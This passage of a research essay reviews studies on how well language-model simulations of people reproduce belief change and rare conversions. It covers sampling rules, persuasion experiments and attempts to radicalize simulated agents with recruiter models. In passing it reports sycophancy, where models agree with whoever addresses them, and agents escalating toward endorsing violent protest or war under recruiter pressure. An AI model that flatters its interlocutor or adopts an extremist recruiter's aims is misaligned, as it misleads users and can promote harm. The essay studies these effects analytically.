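A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the rule squares both probabilities and rescales them, which reduces 0.002 to about 0.000004, a factor of 500. At 2, it raises 0.002 to 0.043, an increase of more than 20 times. Another common rule, nucleus sampling, keeps the most likely options until their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 95 percent, and discards the rest. Not converting already has a probability of 99.8 percent, so this rule would discard conversion.

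In *GRAFT*, Yang and Pan (2026) measured how much such rules matter for rare words, which make up 11.5 percent of the words in their sample of human text. They changed only the sampling rule of GPT-2, an early language model. When the model always picked the most likely next word, it produced no rare words. Choosing among the 50 most likely words gave 5.6 percent, nucleus sampling gave 10.1 percent, and plain sampling gave 14.6 percent. So the same model used rare words less or more often than people do, depending on the sampling rule. Plain sampling also produced more than four times as many non-words as people do, which fits LeBrun and colleagues' finding about garbled sentences.

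A conversion written out in text takes many choices, and this changes the effect of temperature. Suppose an imitation converts only if ten small choices in a row all go the same way, each with probability 0.537. The chance of all ten is again 0.002. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 favors whichever option is already more likely, so the probability of each choice rises to 0.574 and the chance of all ten almost doubles, to 0.0039. The same setting nearly eliminates a conversion that depends on a single unlikely choice. A laboratory that lowered the temperature to keep its imitation steady might therefore get fewer sudden conversions but more gradual ones.

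Further training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, also narrows what a model produces. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, took 16 answers to each prompt from different versions of the language model Olmo 3 and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Two fully trained assistant versions kept 38 and 34 percent of the original model's diversity. On a set of questions about contested values, one of them lost 78 percent. The wording often stayed varied while the meaning converged, so a casual reader could miss the loss. All the versions used the same sampling settings, so the difference comes from the training, and changing the settings afterwards wouldn't be enough to undo it. On some tasks, part of the lost variety was wrong answers, so the reduction isn't always a fault. But an imitation of people is supposed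 to give some of the uncommon answers.

Models without further training do better on calibration, meaning that answers they give a probability of 70 percent are right about 70 percent of the time. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found this even in small models, and for the meanings of answers as well as their exact words, as long as the models answered without reasoning first. It also found that further training can make calibration worse, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports the same problem. These findings are only mildly encouraging for imitations built on the original models. An imitation that predicted 0.2 percent for every trigger would be perfectly calibrated if the average were 0.2 percent, but its estimate for the recruiter would still be 25 times too low.

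### Measuring the rate of a finished imitation

The laboratory can run the judge's imitation through the same year many times, whereas she lives through it only once. The laboratory could therefore measure the imitation's conversion rate far more precisely than anyone could measure hers.

Measuring the rate of a rare event by plain repetition takes many trials. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that if an event is much rarer than one in *n*, *n* trials will almost always give a frequency of zero. To be 95 percent confident that the imitation's rate is below 0.002, the laboratory would need about 1,500 simulated years without a conversion. To be equally confident that it is below 0.000004, the laboratory would need about 750,000.

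Researchers can save much of this effort by breaking a rare event into stages. Suppose one simulated judge in ten starts attending services, one in ten of those goes on to write that her work seems empty, and one in five of those leaves the bench. The overall probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.002, but each stage is common enough to measure with a modest number of runs. After each stage, the researchers drop the runs that didn't reach it and copy those that did. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use a related method for harmful outputs. They use the model's internal activity to judge which unfinished texts seem likelier to end in the rare event, and regularly shift computation towards those. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than plain repetition gives.

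The choice of method can change the conclusion, however. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared several methods on probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that searched for inputs leading to the rare output often found none and estimated the probability as zero, while a method that recombined pieces of the model's internal activity tended to overestimate it. The models were very small, and the rare event was a single next word. Still, a laboratory that relied on one method could wrongly conclude that its imitation never converts, or that it converts too often.

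### Whether training conveys more than the behavior

A person's tendency to convert presumably depends on something more general, such as how she sees herself or what she thinks her life is for, and this affects many small reactions long before any conversion. If a learner could pick up that disposition from ordinary behavior, it might have roughly the right conversion rate even with no conversions in its record. Otherwise, it would have little besides the number of recorded conversions from which to estimate the rate.

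Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They started from the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory that a few core beliefs about oneself shape how a person reacts, what they notice and how they explain events. They chose six such beliefs: that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the three opposites. For each belief, a language model wrote about 343 short first-person reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. At most 1.2 percent of the reactions contained words naming the belief. The researchers then trained ten language models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on the reactions for one belief at a time.

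The models were tested on a questionnaire by clinicians with 96 situations, each followed by six possible replies, one for each belief. The analysis focused on five kinds of question that the training hadn't covered, including how a person copes, what they remember and why they think something happened. Before training, the models chose the reply for any given belief 16.7 percent of the time on average, as expected by chance. Afterwards they chose the reply for the trained belief 31 to 41 percent of the time.

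A general shift towards gloomy or cheerful replies explained only part of this effect. If only the tone had changed, the trained belief should have made up a third of the replies that shared its tone, but it made up about half. Training on neutral reactions to the same events didn't produce the effect.

The training also changed behavior on unrelated tasks. On factual questions that both versions could answer correctly, models trained on "incapable" reactions chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as models trained on "capable" ones. That phrase appeared in only 4 of the 343 "incapable" reactions, so the models had learned more than a way of talking, whether or not what they learned counts as a belief.

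The size of the shift also depended on how the reactions were presented. In one model, it was 22 points when the reactions were the model's own replies, 16.5 when the same sentences appeared as the thoughts of someone called Sam, 13.8 as entries in the model's own thought record, and 11.2 as examples on a therapy worksheet. The thought record was also in the first person but had less effect than Sam's thoughts, so Wu and colleagues think the shift was largest because the model produced the reactions as its own replies, not because they used the word "I". An imitation trained to give the judge's replies as its own might pick up more of her outlook than one trained on the same remarks written as a diary.

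It is much less clear that this would carry over to a tendency to convert, which depends on circumstances. The judge keeps her outlook through ordinary years and might give it up after a bereavement. The trained beliefs hardly responded to circumstances. When the researchers subtracted the score each reply got after the bare prompt "Say something", the shift in one model fell to 6.1 points and was no longer specific to the trained belief. They also didn't test whether long conversations or contrary evidence would change the beliefs.

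Each training set also expressed a single belief, and mixing in reactions from another belief weakened the effect. A real person's record expresses a mix of beliefs, probably most of all in the months before a conversion. If imitation learning generally works this way, it may reproduce the judge's settled outlook better than the conditions under which she would abandon it. Her imitation would then be less likely to convert than she is.

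## How simulated people respond to an argument, compared with the people themselves

An argument is the easiest trigger to study, because a researcher can give the same words to a person and to a simulation of that person, which is impossible with a trigger like bereavement. Several groups of researchers have made this comparison, and their results show how readily simulated people change their minds and which arguments persuade them. These studies measured changes in belief on single questions, so they provide only indirect evidence about conversion.

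### 391 people and their simulations

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, recruited 391 British adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants used a five-point scale to rate their agreement with three statements, one each about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football, and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. After each rating, they read three comments from ChangeMyView, rated the statement again, and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. This produced 1,173 pairs of ratings.

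The researchers then used six language models to simulate every participant. They gave each model the participant's demographic details, personality scores, familiarity with the topic and starting position, and the same three comments, then asked for the participant's final position.

| Model | Average error, in scale points | Average difference, person minus simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 0.64 | −0.02 |
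| Claude-Opus-4.6 | 0.68 | −0.06 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.90 | 0.12 |

One point is the distance between "agree" and "strongly agree". In the last column, errors in opposite directions cancel out. Only Llama's difference there was too large to explain by chance. GPT-5-Mini had almost no average difference but the second-largest average error, so a poll of its simulated people would have been about right even though it was often wrong about individuals.

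After reading the comments, the simulations changed their ratings more often than people did, but in smaller steps, often of one point. Many people kept their original rating. When the averages include those who didn't move, the simulations still moved slightly more than people, and their shifts varied less in size. Most of the models also leaned towards neutral and produced too few simulated people with extreme views.

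Pohl and colleagues suggest that models trained to follow instructions may tend to make a change whenever the prompt mentions that they could, but they didn't test this. They tested whether further training causes the errors by comparing successive versions of Olmo 3, and found that accuracy neither rose nor fell consistently. The Olmo versions were among 18 extra models. Among the others, from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 families, larger models usually made smaller errors. The best Gemma-4 model, with 31 billion parameters, had an average error of 0.69, and the best Qwen3.5 model, with 27 billion, had 0.78. However, the Qwen3.5 model with 2 billion parameters did worse than the one with 0.8 billion. Size also didn't predict whether a model's errors leaned in one direction.

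The starting position mattered much more than the rest of the persona. When the six models had to guess the starting position from the other details, they guessed too few extreme views, and the final positions of all six then differed systematically from the real people's. Leaving out the demographic details, the personality scores or both made no consistent difference in the three models the researchers tested this way.

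The judge's laboratory would know her starting position on most things. But after its imitation had answered a few hundred letters, each new starting position would come partly from the imitation itself. Pohl and colleagues call this simulation drift. They expect errors to build up as simulated positions move away from realistic ones, although they inferred this from single updates and didn't run a long simulation.

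The simulations' rankings of the three comments also had almost no relation to those of the people they were playing, with average correlations between −0.04 and 0.02. People disagreed with each other about which comments were convincing, whereas each model tended to favor the same comments whoever it was playing. A simulated crowd might therefore resist most arguments and then all be persuaded by the same one.

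Wording affected some of the simulations too. Among Gemini's simulated people, those who saw the statement that everyone should receive a basic income lowered their support by 0.54 points after reading the comments, while those who saw the opposite statement lowered theirs by only 0.05. Real participants lowered theirs by 0.43 and 0.36 points, respectively.

### Arguments that had worked on someone

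*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used arguments whose effect on a real person was already known. On ChangeMyView, the person who wrote a post awards a "delta" to a reply that changed their view. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta. Eight models played the post's writer and judged each reply separately.

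Half the replies had succeeded, so a coin toss would have been right half the time. Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. With an evenly split sample, this means that GPT-4o-mini was right 54 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 was right 59 percent of the time.

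The models did poorly, but the task was hard. They had no information about the author beyond the post, and no human readers attempted the task for comparison. Some of the "unsuccessful" replies may also have changed the author's view later, after more discussion. Still, the models agreed with one another more than with the authors, so they seem to share a standard for convincing arguments that real authors don't.

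The models made similar numbers of errors but of different kinds. GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-72B and GLM-4.7 erred mostly by rejecting replies that had worked, while Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, Qwen2.5-32B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.5 erred mostly by accepting replies that had failed. The two Qwen models erred in opposite directions even though they are two sizes of the same design. The table shows the two most extreme models and the most balanced one, with error rates recalculated separately for successful and unsuccessful replies.

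| Model and role | Successful replies rejected | Unsuccessful replies accepted | All replies accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 as the author | 62% | 27% | 33% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 as the author | 43% | 44% | 50% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite as the author | 16% | 75% | 80% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite as an observer | 76% | 17% | 20% |

MiniMax accepted half of the replies, exactly the same share as the people it was simulating, but its decision differed from theirs on more than two in five. It was also inconsistent, giving the same answer in all three runs for only 58.5 percent of the replies.

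GLM might look less resistant on the forum itself, where most replies presumably fail to persuade, than it does in this sample. Suppose only 5 percent of replies persuade the person they address. GLM would change its position after 38 percent of those and 27 percent of the rest, or about 27 percent of all replies, which is more than five times as often as the people themselves. The same calculation gives 76 percent for Gemini. So even the most resistant model may change its position too often in ordinary use, which fits Pohl and colleagues' finding that simulations change position more often than people.

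In a second version of the experiment, shown in the last row of the table, Chen and colleagues told the models to judge as outside observers whether the reply had changed the author's view. All eight became more resistant, and Gemini went from accepting 80 percent of the replies to 20 percent. People usually show the opposite bias and think others are easier to persuade than themselves. Chen and colleagues link the models' behavior to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with whoever is talking to them. A model playing the author receives the argument as a message addressed to it, while an observer only reads about it.

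The judge's laboratory would have to choose between having the system answer a stranger's letter as the judge and asking it to predict how the judge would answer. With a model like Gemini, the first method would show the judge giving in about four times as often as the second, even though the two requests sound the same.

Emotional appeals seemed to work less well on the models than on people. Purely emotional replies changed the view of 42 percent of the real authors but only 24 percent of the simulated ones, averaged over the eight models. But only about 60 of the 6,032 replies were purely emotional. Replies that combined emotion with reasoning and claims of credibility were much more common, and they worked better on the models (66 percent) than on people (57 percent). So the models may respond more to credentials and experience than people do, but it is less clear that they respond less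 to emotion.

Across the whole sample, people were more likely to award a delta when a reply used different vocabulary from the original post, while the models favored replies whose vocabulary stayed close to it. If this carries over to conversion, an imitation would be harder than a person to convert to an unfamiliar worldview, but easier to lead there in small steps from things it had already said.

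### Beliefs during a conversation

Ratings before and after an argument don't show when a belief changed. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, had people argue with GPT-5 and report their belief on a 100-point scale after each of its messages. The researchers sorted 84 conversations about whether social media makes people stupid into two groups. The 44 people in one group moved by an average of 4 points, while the 40 in the other moved by an average of 44, with a large shift early on and a partial return later.

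Even on a 100-point scale, many people hardly moved, and others moved a long way. This suggests that Pohl and colleagues' result isn't just an effect of their coarse scale, on which a small change of mind might not register. The sorting method had to produce two groups, so it doesn't prove that people come in two kinds.

Moore and colleagues also tested simulated people, some of whom changed their views greatly for no good reason. In one test, the persuader gave no arguments and only repeated in every message that the statement was true, or that it was false. Ordinary language models playing people moved about 8 points further on average after this repetition than after GPT-5's arguments. One simulated person moved from 3 to 92 on whether governments should have the right to censor the Internet after repetition, but by less than a point after real arguments. The researchers didn't test repetition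 alone on real people, but few would move 89 points after hearing the same sentence four times.

Some jumps also happened in only one direction. A simulated person who began at 1 on whether felons should regain the right to vote rose to 93 after hearing the case for it, while one who began at 99 and heard the case against stayed at 99. Moore and colleagues note that models are sometimes easier to persuade towards liberal positions than away from them. If that happened here, the model may simply have dropped the persona and given its own usual answer, which an observer could easily mistake for a conversion.

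To get steadier behavior, Moore and colleagues built a simulated person with explicit, linked beliefs, each with a probability. A language model splits each message into separate claims. A fixed rule raises or lowers the probabilities of the beliefs each claim affects, and the model writes a reply that fits the new probabilities. Repetition moved this version less than arguments did. Another language model rated its conversations 81 out of 100 for how human they seemed, compared with 80 for real people and about 64 for the ordinary simulations.

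However, it was barely better than the ordinary simulations at predicting the beliefs of particular people. Its average error was 0.143 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.145 for the ordinary simulations. Using the beliefs of another real person who had started with similar ones as the prediction gave an error of 0.151. So even when two people have very similar beliefs, much of their response to an argument is left undetermined.

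### Rules for updating a belief

Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, took a related approach and told language models to follow equations from psychology and economics. One equation, Grether's model, extends Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. For a trial it can be written as

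odds of guilt after the evidence = *L*^β × (odds before)^α

where *L* is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the defendant were guilty. With both exponents equal to 1, this is Bayes' rule. A juror with a low β underreacts to evidence, and one with a high α gives too much weight to what they already believed. Suppose a juror starts at 20 percent, which is odds of 1 to 4, and hears evidence with *L* = 8. Bayes' rule gives odds of 2 to 1, or 67 percent. With β at 0.5 and α at 1, the juror reaches only 41 percent.

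Cheng and colleagues fitted the two exponents to verdicts from 446 sessions of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, covering more than 56,000 cases. With the stronger language models, simulations that followed these equations matched the real verdicts about 5 to 9 percent more often than simulations that relied on a persona. Part of this gain may come from fitting the exponents to verdicts. Verdicts are also final decisions, and nobody recorded how the jurors' beliefs changed as they listened, so the result does not show that the equations match how people change their minds.

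In Grether's model, a strong belief can weaken without any evidence against it. If α is below 1, even a message with no bearing on the question (*L* = 1) moves the belief towards 50 percent. With α at 0.8, 90 percent confidence falls to 85 percent after one such message and to 56 percent after ten. The pull towards neutral that Pohl and colleagues found could have a similar effect if it operated at every update.

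The model can describe a stubborn person or a gullible one, but sudden changes are harder to fit. If a person rejects an argument for twenty years and then accepts it one evening, the exponents themselves must have changed, and the equation doesn't explain why they would.

### Training on records of people changing their minds

The simulations described so far all used general-purpose models that researchers had instructed to play someone. Experiments with models trained on human records are closer to the judge's case. *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) put 2,788 Americans into 697 groups of four to discuss one of 107 topics, such as whether euthanasia can be justified. Participants gave a private opinion, chatted with the other three one at a time, and then gave a private opinion again.

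Language models playing these participants came to agree with one another much more than the real groups did. The researchers then trained three small models on part of the human record to predict what each participant wrote next. This brought agreement in the simulated groups closer to that in the real ones, even on topics absent from the training. Individual opinions still changed differently in the simulated groups than in the real ones.

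This is the most encouraging result here for the laboratory because it suggests that some of the excessive readiness to agree comes from using general-purpose models, and that a suitable record can reduce it. But this record was unusually good because, unlike ordinary text, it included the people who were not persuaded. The sessions also lasted only half an hour, so the models had no lasting changes to learn from.

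### Sixteen surveys without a test of change

A test of lasting change would have to follow the same people for months or years. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) seems at first to do this. Zhang and Ma used a study that surveyed Americans 16 times between April 2020 and January 2021, and simulated the participants' answers to each survey.

But they rebuilt each simulated person for every survey, using other answers the participant had given in that same survey. If someone's outlook changed between June and July, the July simulation started from the July answers. The accuracy scores therefore measure how well a model can infer some of a person's opinions from others held at the same time, not whether a simulation built in April would have changed as its human did by January.

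Zhang and Ma came closer to testing change when they kept the personas the same but added or removed the survey date and a description of the pandemic at that point. This hardly affected accuracy, which stayed between 76.5 and 77 percent for one of the models, even though the models usually recognized the date and the events when asked. Telling a simulated person the date therefore seems to be a poor substitute for simulating their experience of the preceding months.

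Zhang and Ma also found that simulated answers clustered too closely around the average. In one experiment, about 45 percent of people typically refuse a hypothetical vaccine, but Zhang and Ma report refusal rates between 0.2 and 9.4 percent for five models. If simulations can so greatly underestimate a choice that almost half of people make, their rates for something as rare as conversion deserve little trust.

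A proper test would build a simulation from a person's early answers, give it the events that the person then went through, and compare how the two changed. The data already exist. *Synthetic Personalities* points out that long-running household surveys repeatedly ask the same people about their values and also record changes in their lives. The test would have to score the changes themselves, because realistic answers don't guarantee realistic changes. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) reports that better prompts made simulated answers look more like human ones without improving the models' estimates of how much an intervention changes people.

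### Fewer jumps and more drift

If simulated people change position more often than the people themselves, but by smaller steps, this might suggest that imitations convert less and drift more. Suppose, as an invented example, that each argument has a 10 percent chance of moving a person three points and a 40 percent chance of moving her imitation one point, and that each otherwise stays put. The person moves 0.3 points on average and the imitation 0.4, so the imitation looks slightly more changeable, even though no single argument ever moves it three points.

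The imitation's frequent small steps also make it drift further than the person, but only if something keeps pushing in the same direction. If ten arguments all push the same way, and we ignore the ends of the scale, the imitation moves four points on average and the person three. If each step is equally likely to go either way, many of the imitation's small steps cancel out, and its typical (root-mean-square) distance from the start after ten arguments is two points, compared with three for the person.

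The pull towards neutral might make the judge's imitation gradually lose its strong convictions without taking up new ones. A correspondent who keeps arguing for the same conclusion might also change its views.

The evidence that simulated people yield too often is fairly good, because it comes from different experiments with different models. The evidence that they rarely change their opinions by a large amount is weaker. Moore and colleagues found some that moved almost the full length of the scale, though for bad reasons. Some of the large human changes in Pohl and colleagues' study could also be mistakes, since half of the participants rated a negated statement and a few may have misread it once. Such noise is probably limited, because in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), control participants, who did not discuss the issue with a language model, gave very similar opinions both times, with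 a correlation of 0.94.

The temperature settings may also have removed some of the large changes in position from the simulations. Pohl and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7. Chen and colleagues used 0.1, which reduces a 40 percent chance of changing position to less than 2 percent. Pohl and colleagues also tried temperatures of 0 and 2.0 on three models and saw no clear effect on whether the errors leaned in one direction. Large changes in opposite directions would cancel out in that test, so it doesn't show how often they occur.

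The choice of people and topics makes it harder still to extend the pattern to conversion. The people who posted their views on ChangeMyView had asked strangers to challenge them. Pohl and colleagues avoided topics so close to people's identity that nobody would change their mind. The judge would presumably defend her faith or her belief in the rule of law much harder than her views on penalty shootouts. If her imitation gave up all of these equally easily, it would exaggerate her tendency to convert, and experiments on penalty shootouts wouldn't reveal this.

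These experiments also measured opinions within minutes of the argument, when some of the people Moore and colleagues studied were already returning to their earlier views. And a changed opinion may not change what a person does. In the human data that *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* analyzes, the correlation between people's beliefs and their actions was only 0.11. An imitation might therefore match every opinion the judge expressed after reading a stranger's letters and still be wrong about whether she would resign.

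## Attempts to radicalize simulated people, alone and in groups

Recruiters rarely rely on a single argument. They keep talking for days or weeks, preferably among people who already agree with them. Several groups of researchers have put language models under this kind of pressure. The models' answers changed a lot, often more than people's answers probably would have. It is much less clear whether these changes resemble conversion.

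### Thirty turns with a recruiter

For *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026), Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues built 3,309 simulated people, each from one respondent's answers to the 2024 General Social Survey. One was a 34-year-old part-time secretary in a large northeastern city, a Catholic who seldom went to church and thought you can't be too careful with people. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, played these people, and a second copy played the recruiter.

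The recruiter first chatted with its target until it identified a belief that mattered to the target. Most of the published examples are mild, such as the belief that retirement improves the quality of life. The target then named a related belief. From a list of ten trivial opinions, it also picked the one that appealed to it least, for example that tea is more relaxing than coffee.

Each target then went through separate 30-turn conversations. In the "resonance" condition, the recruiter tried to make the target more extreme about the belief that already mattered. In the "persuasion" condition, it did the same with the trivial opinion. Each condition had a control in which the partner discussed the same belief neutrally. Every five turns, the researchers asked the target six things:

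- how important the belief was to it
- how warmly it felt towards people who shared the belief, compared with people who opposed it
- how much money it would give each month to support the belief
- how many hours a week it would spend on the belief
- whether it would join a protest for the belief that might turn violent
- whether it would go to war for the belief

They kept these questions and answers out of the conversation's context, so that one round of questions couldn't affect the next.

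Pressure about the trivial opinion raised all six measures compared with the control. Support for violent protest fell at first, with or without pressure, and the pressured targets scored slightly higher than the controls only after about ten turns. Their willingness to go to war was higher throughout. But the opinions were about tea and coffee, or violets and roses, so a growing willingness to fight a war over them looks more like an improvised scene escalating than a person acquiring a conviction.

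To compare the two conditions, Seckin and colleagues subtracted each control and then took the difference:

Δ = (resonance − its control) − (persuasion − its control)

Suppose importance reaches 4.8 under resonance, compared with 4.2 in its control, and 3.0 under persuasion, compared with 2.6 in its control. Then Δ is (4.8 − 4.2) − (3.0 − 2.6) = 0.2. In the experiment, Δ was positive for all six measures and grew as the conversations went on. It was already positive at the start, which Seckin and colleagues attribute to the target's existing attachment to the important belief. This is a little puzzling, because subtracting the control should have removed the effect of any such attachment.

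The persuasion condition is closer to conversion, because it is an attempt to move an idea from the edge of a person's concerns to the centre. Resonance makes people more fervent about what they already care about. If the result carries over to better imitations, it would be easier to make the judge's imitation a zealot for the rule of law than to make it a nun.

When the recruiter worked on the important belief, the target's scores for the related belief rose too, while its scores for the trivial opinion stayed low. Seckin and colleagues take this as evidence against two other explanations, that scores rise in any long conversation or that the target agrees with everything. It is good evidence against the first but weaker against the second, because the related beliefs were often near-paraphrases of the important ones. For example, one target believed that time outdoors improves well-being,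 and its related belief was that fresh air and hard work promote clarity. A model that had spent twenty turns praising the outdoors would probably praise fresh air too.

Some of the recruiters' tactics were emotional and others were based on claims of fact. All of them worked better than neutral discussion. Most of the effect came within the first few turns, after which the scores leveled off or fell. No tactic was best on every measure.

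The target may also have copied some of its answers from its partner. To keep the recruiter extreme, the researchers gave it fixed attitudes: 100 degrees of warmth towards supporters and 0 towards opponents, 80 hours a week, and $10,000 a month. The neutral partner had 50 degrees for both groups, no hours and no money. The questionnaire asked about these same quantities, so a target that copied its partner's figures would look radicalized with the recruiter and calm with the neutral partner, even if it treated the belief itself no differently. The instructions contained no figures for protest or war, so copying can't explain those results as easily.

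Late in the resonance conversations, 6 to 8 percent of answers dropped the persona and stated that an AI has no feelings, time or money. Leaving these answers out didn't change the overall pattern, and a second model, Qwen3-8B, gave similar results. But rewording the question about war changed the results for that question.

Nobody put people through the same procedure. Seckin and colleagues say that language models are not models of humans, that radicalizing people would be unethical, and that people, unlike models, would remember the questionnaires. The first two points are hard to dispute where violence is concerned. But half an hour of pressure about tea would harm nobody, and researchers could question a different group of people at each stage. Seckin and colleagues also left open whether the new positions would survive counterarguments. All the answers came from within the conversation,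 so the experiment doesn't show that any change outlasted it.

### Five extremists among 104 agents

In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) placed 104 agents (language models that act repeatedly and keep a memory) in a network where each had about six neighbors. Five were extremists, instructed to recruit others and never change their own views. The other 99 had ordinary personas. In each round, each ordinary agent received messages that had spread through the network, rated six statements on a seven-point scale, and wrote a diary entry that it would see in the next round.

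In one scenario, the agents discussed an election. The extremists backed an outsider candidate and thought the whole system was rigged. The table shows how far the average rating moved towards the extremists'.

| Model | All 104 agents, final | 99 ordinary agents, after one round | 99 ordinary agents, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.78 | 2.79 | 2.72 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.89 | 2.78 | 2.83 |
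| Qwen3.6-Plus | 2.86 | 2.82 | 2.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.90 | 2.46 | 0.74 |

The first column gives the main result, which includes the extremists. Their fixed answers would have raised the average by 0.20 points even if nobody else had changed their answers. That is a negligible share of the figures for the first three models, but more than a fifth of Claude's.

The ordinary agents started about 4.1 points away from the extremists on average, so with three of the models they moved roughly two thirds of the way toward them, mostly in a single round. Claude's agents moved almost as far at first but then largely went back, most of them in the second round. After only one round, all four models would have seemed about equally easy to radicalize.

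The number of extremists made almost no difference. In a second scenario, about a banking crisis, ordinary agents moved 2.79 points with one extremist, 2.80 with five and 2.76 with ten. Either one extremist can influence the whole group, or the extremists didn't cause most of the movement. One could be enough, since agents passed the message on and it could eventually reach everyone. But Chen and colleagues measured the change from a survey taken before any discussion, and they didn't run the same discussion without extremists. A hundred agents who spend five rounds reading and writing about failing banks might become alarmed without any extremists.

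They ran such a control for a different task, the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or exploit each other. With GPT-5.5, players cooperated 95 percent of the time without extremists and 83 percent with five players who never cooperated. The 83 percent again includes the extremists' own moves, which were about 5 percent of the total. Another 5 percent were their opponents' moves against them, and these opponents mostly stopped cooperating with them after being exploited. Together, these two sets of moves could explain about two thirds of the drop. Refusing to cooperate with someone who keeps exploiting you is ordinary prudence and doesn't require a change in values.

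The ordinary personas also gave the models little basis for resisting. The published example describes a 33-year-old married woman's income, education, empathy and sense of duty, but none of her political opinions. So the model had to make up her views on the election before the discussion, and the extremists' messages were the most specific political material in its context. Pohl and colleagues found with single arguments that a simulated person's starting position matters far more than the rest of the persona. The judge's imitation would have ten years of recorded opinions to draw on, so it might resist much better than these agents did.

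The diaries carried changes from one round to the next, which makes this a slightly better test of persistence than a single conversation. But the simulation lasted five rounds at most, and the extremists kept talking throughout. Testing whether the ordinary agents would have kept their new views would have required removing the extremists and continuing the simulation.

### Agreement and imitation of the partner

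Models also agree with each other when nobody is trying to radicalize them, so the recruiters may not account for all of the effect. In *The Social Laboratory* (2025), agents built on a very small model, Llama 3.2 3B, held 362 debates under a neutral moderator. The agents were not told to reach agreement, but their final positions had an average similarity score of 0.88 after three rounds and 0.89 after seven. The score may exaggerate the consensus because it compares the meaning of the texts, and two statements about the same topic can be fairly similar in meaning even when they disagree.

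Chuang and colleagues' four-person discussions gave people and simulated participants the same topics and format, so the two can be compared directly. In 20 groups that human raters also scored, private disagreement fell by 0.11 points among people and by 0.33 among simulated participants played by Llama 3.1 8B without training on the human discussions. Disagreement in what participants said publicly fell by 0.12 points for people and 0.24 for the simulations. Seckin and colleagues' targets ran on a version of the same model. If private disagreement falls three times as much among its simulated participants as among people in a friendly chat, the same tendency probably explains part of the targets' response to a recruiter.

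Models that talk to each other for long enough can also drop their assigned roles. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) ran more than 2,500 conversations between agents with different roles, most of them in business transactions. In up to 70 percent of the conversations, depending on the model and the task, an agent dropped its role and began talking like its partner. This tended to happen after seven or more turns. Models that reason before answering did it less, but still in about a third of conversations. An observer might think that a simulated customer who starts talking like the salesman has been persuaded.

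Echoing may result partly from how researchers set up the conversation. In *SPASM* (2026), changing how each agent's context presented the earlier messages eliminated echoing, with the same personas and the same model. Shekkizhar and colleagues doubt that poor experimental design fully explains echoing, but they also reduced it, to 9 percent, by requiring replies in a fixed structure. Echoing is unlikely to explain everything Seckin and colleagues found, because most of their measures rose sharply in the first few turns, before echoing usually begins. It could well have helped keep the scores high for the remaining twenty turns.

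### Creeds that spread among agents

The best-known early experiment on religion among agents is *Project Sid* (2024), in which the company Altera put 500 agents into the video game Minecraft. Twenty were priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion that worships a Flying Spaghetti Monster, and had instructions to convert the others. The number of converts was still rising after two hours.

The researchers counted an agent as a direct convert once it had said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an indirect convert if it had said only "pasta" or "spaghetti". By this measure, an agent that told a priest to stop talking about the Spaghetti Monster counted as a direct convert. Agents could move from unconverted to indirect to direct convert but never back, so the count couldn't fall, and its steady rise is no evidence that any agent's faith lasted. The result also comes from a single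 run.

A more spontaneous case seemed to appear in January 2026 on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Within days the network had a religion called Crustafarianism, based on lobsters and shedding shells. Qazinform's *AI agents create social network and launch digital religion* quoted a user saying his agent had designed the faith by itself, and reported that it had recruited 43 "prophets" by the next morning. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), an early analysis of Moltbook, describes sermons, testimonials and doctrinal disputes.

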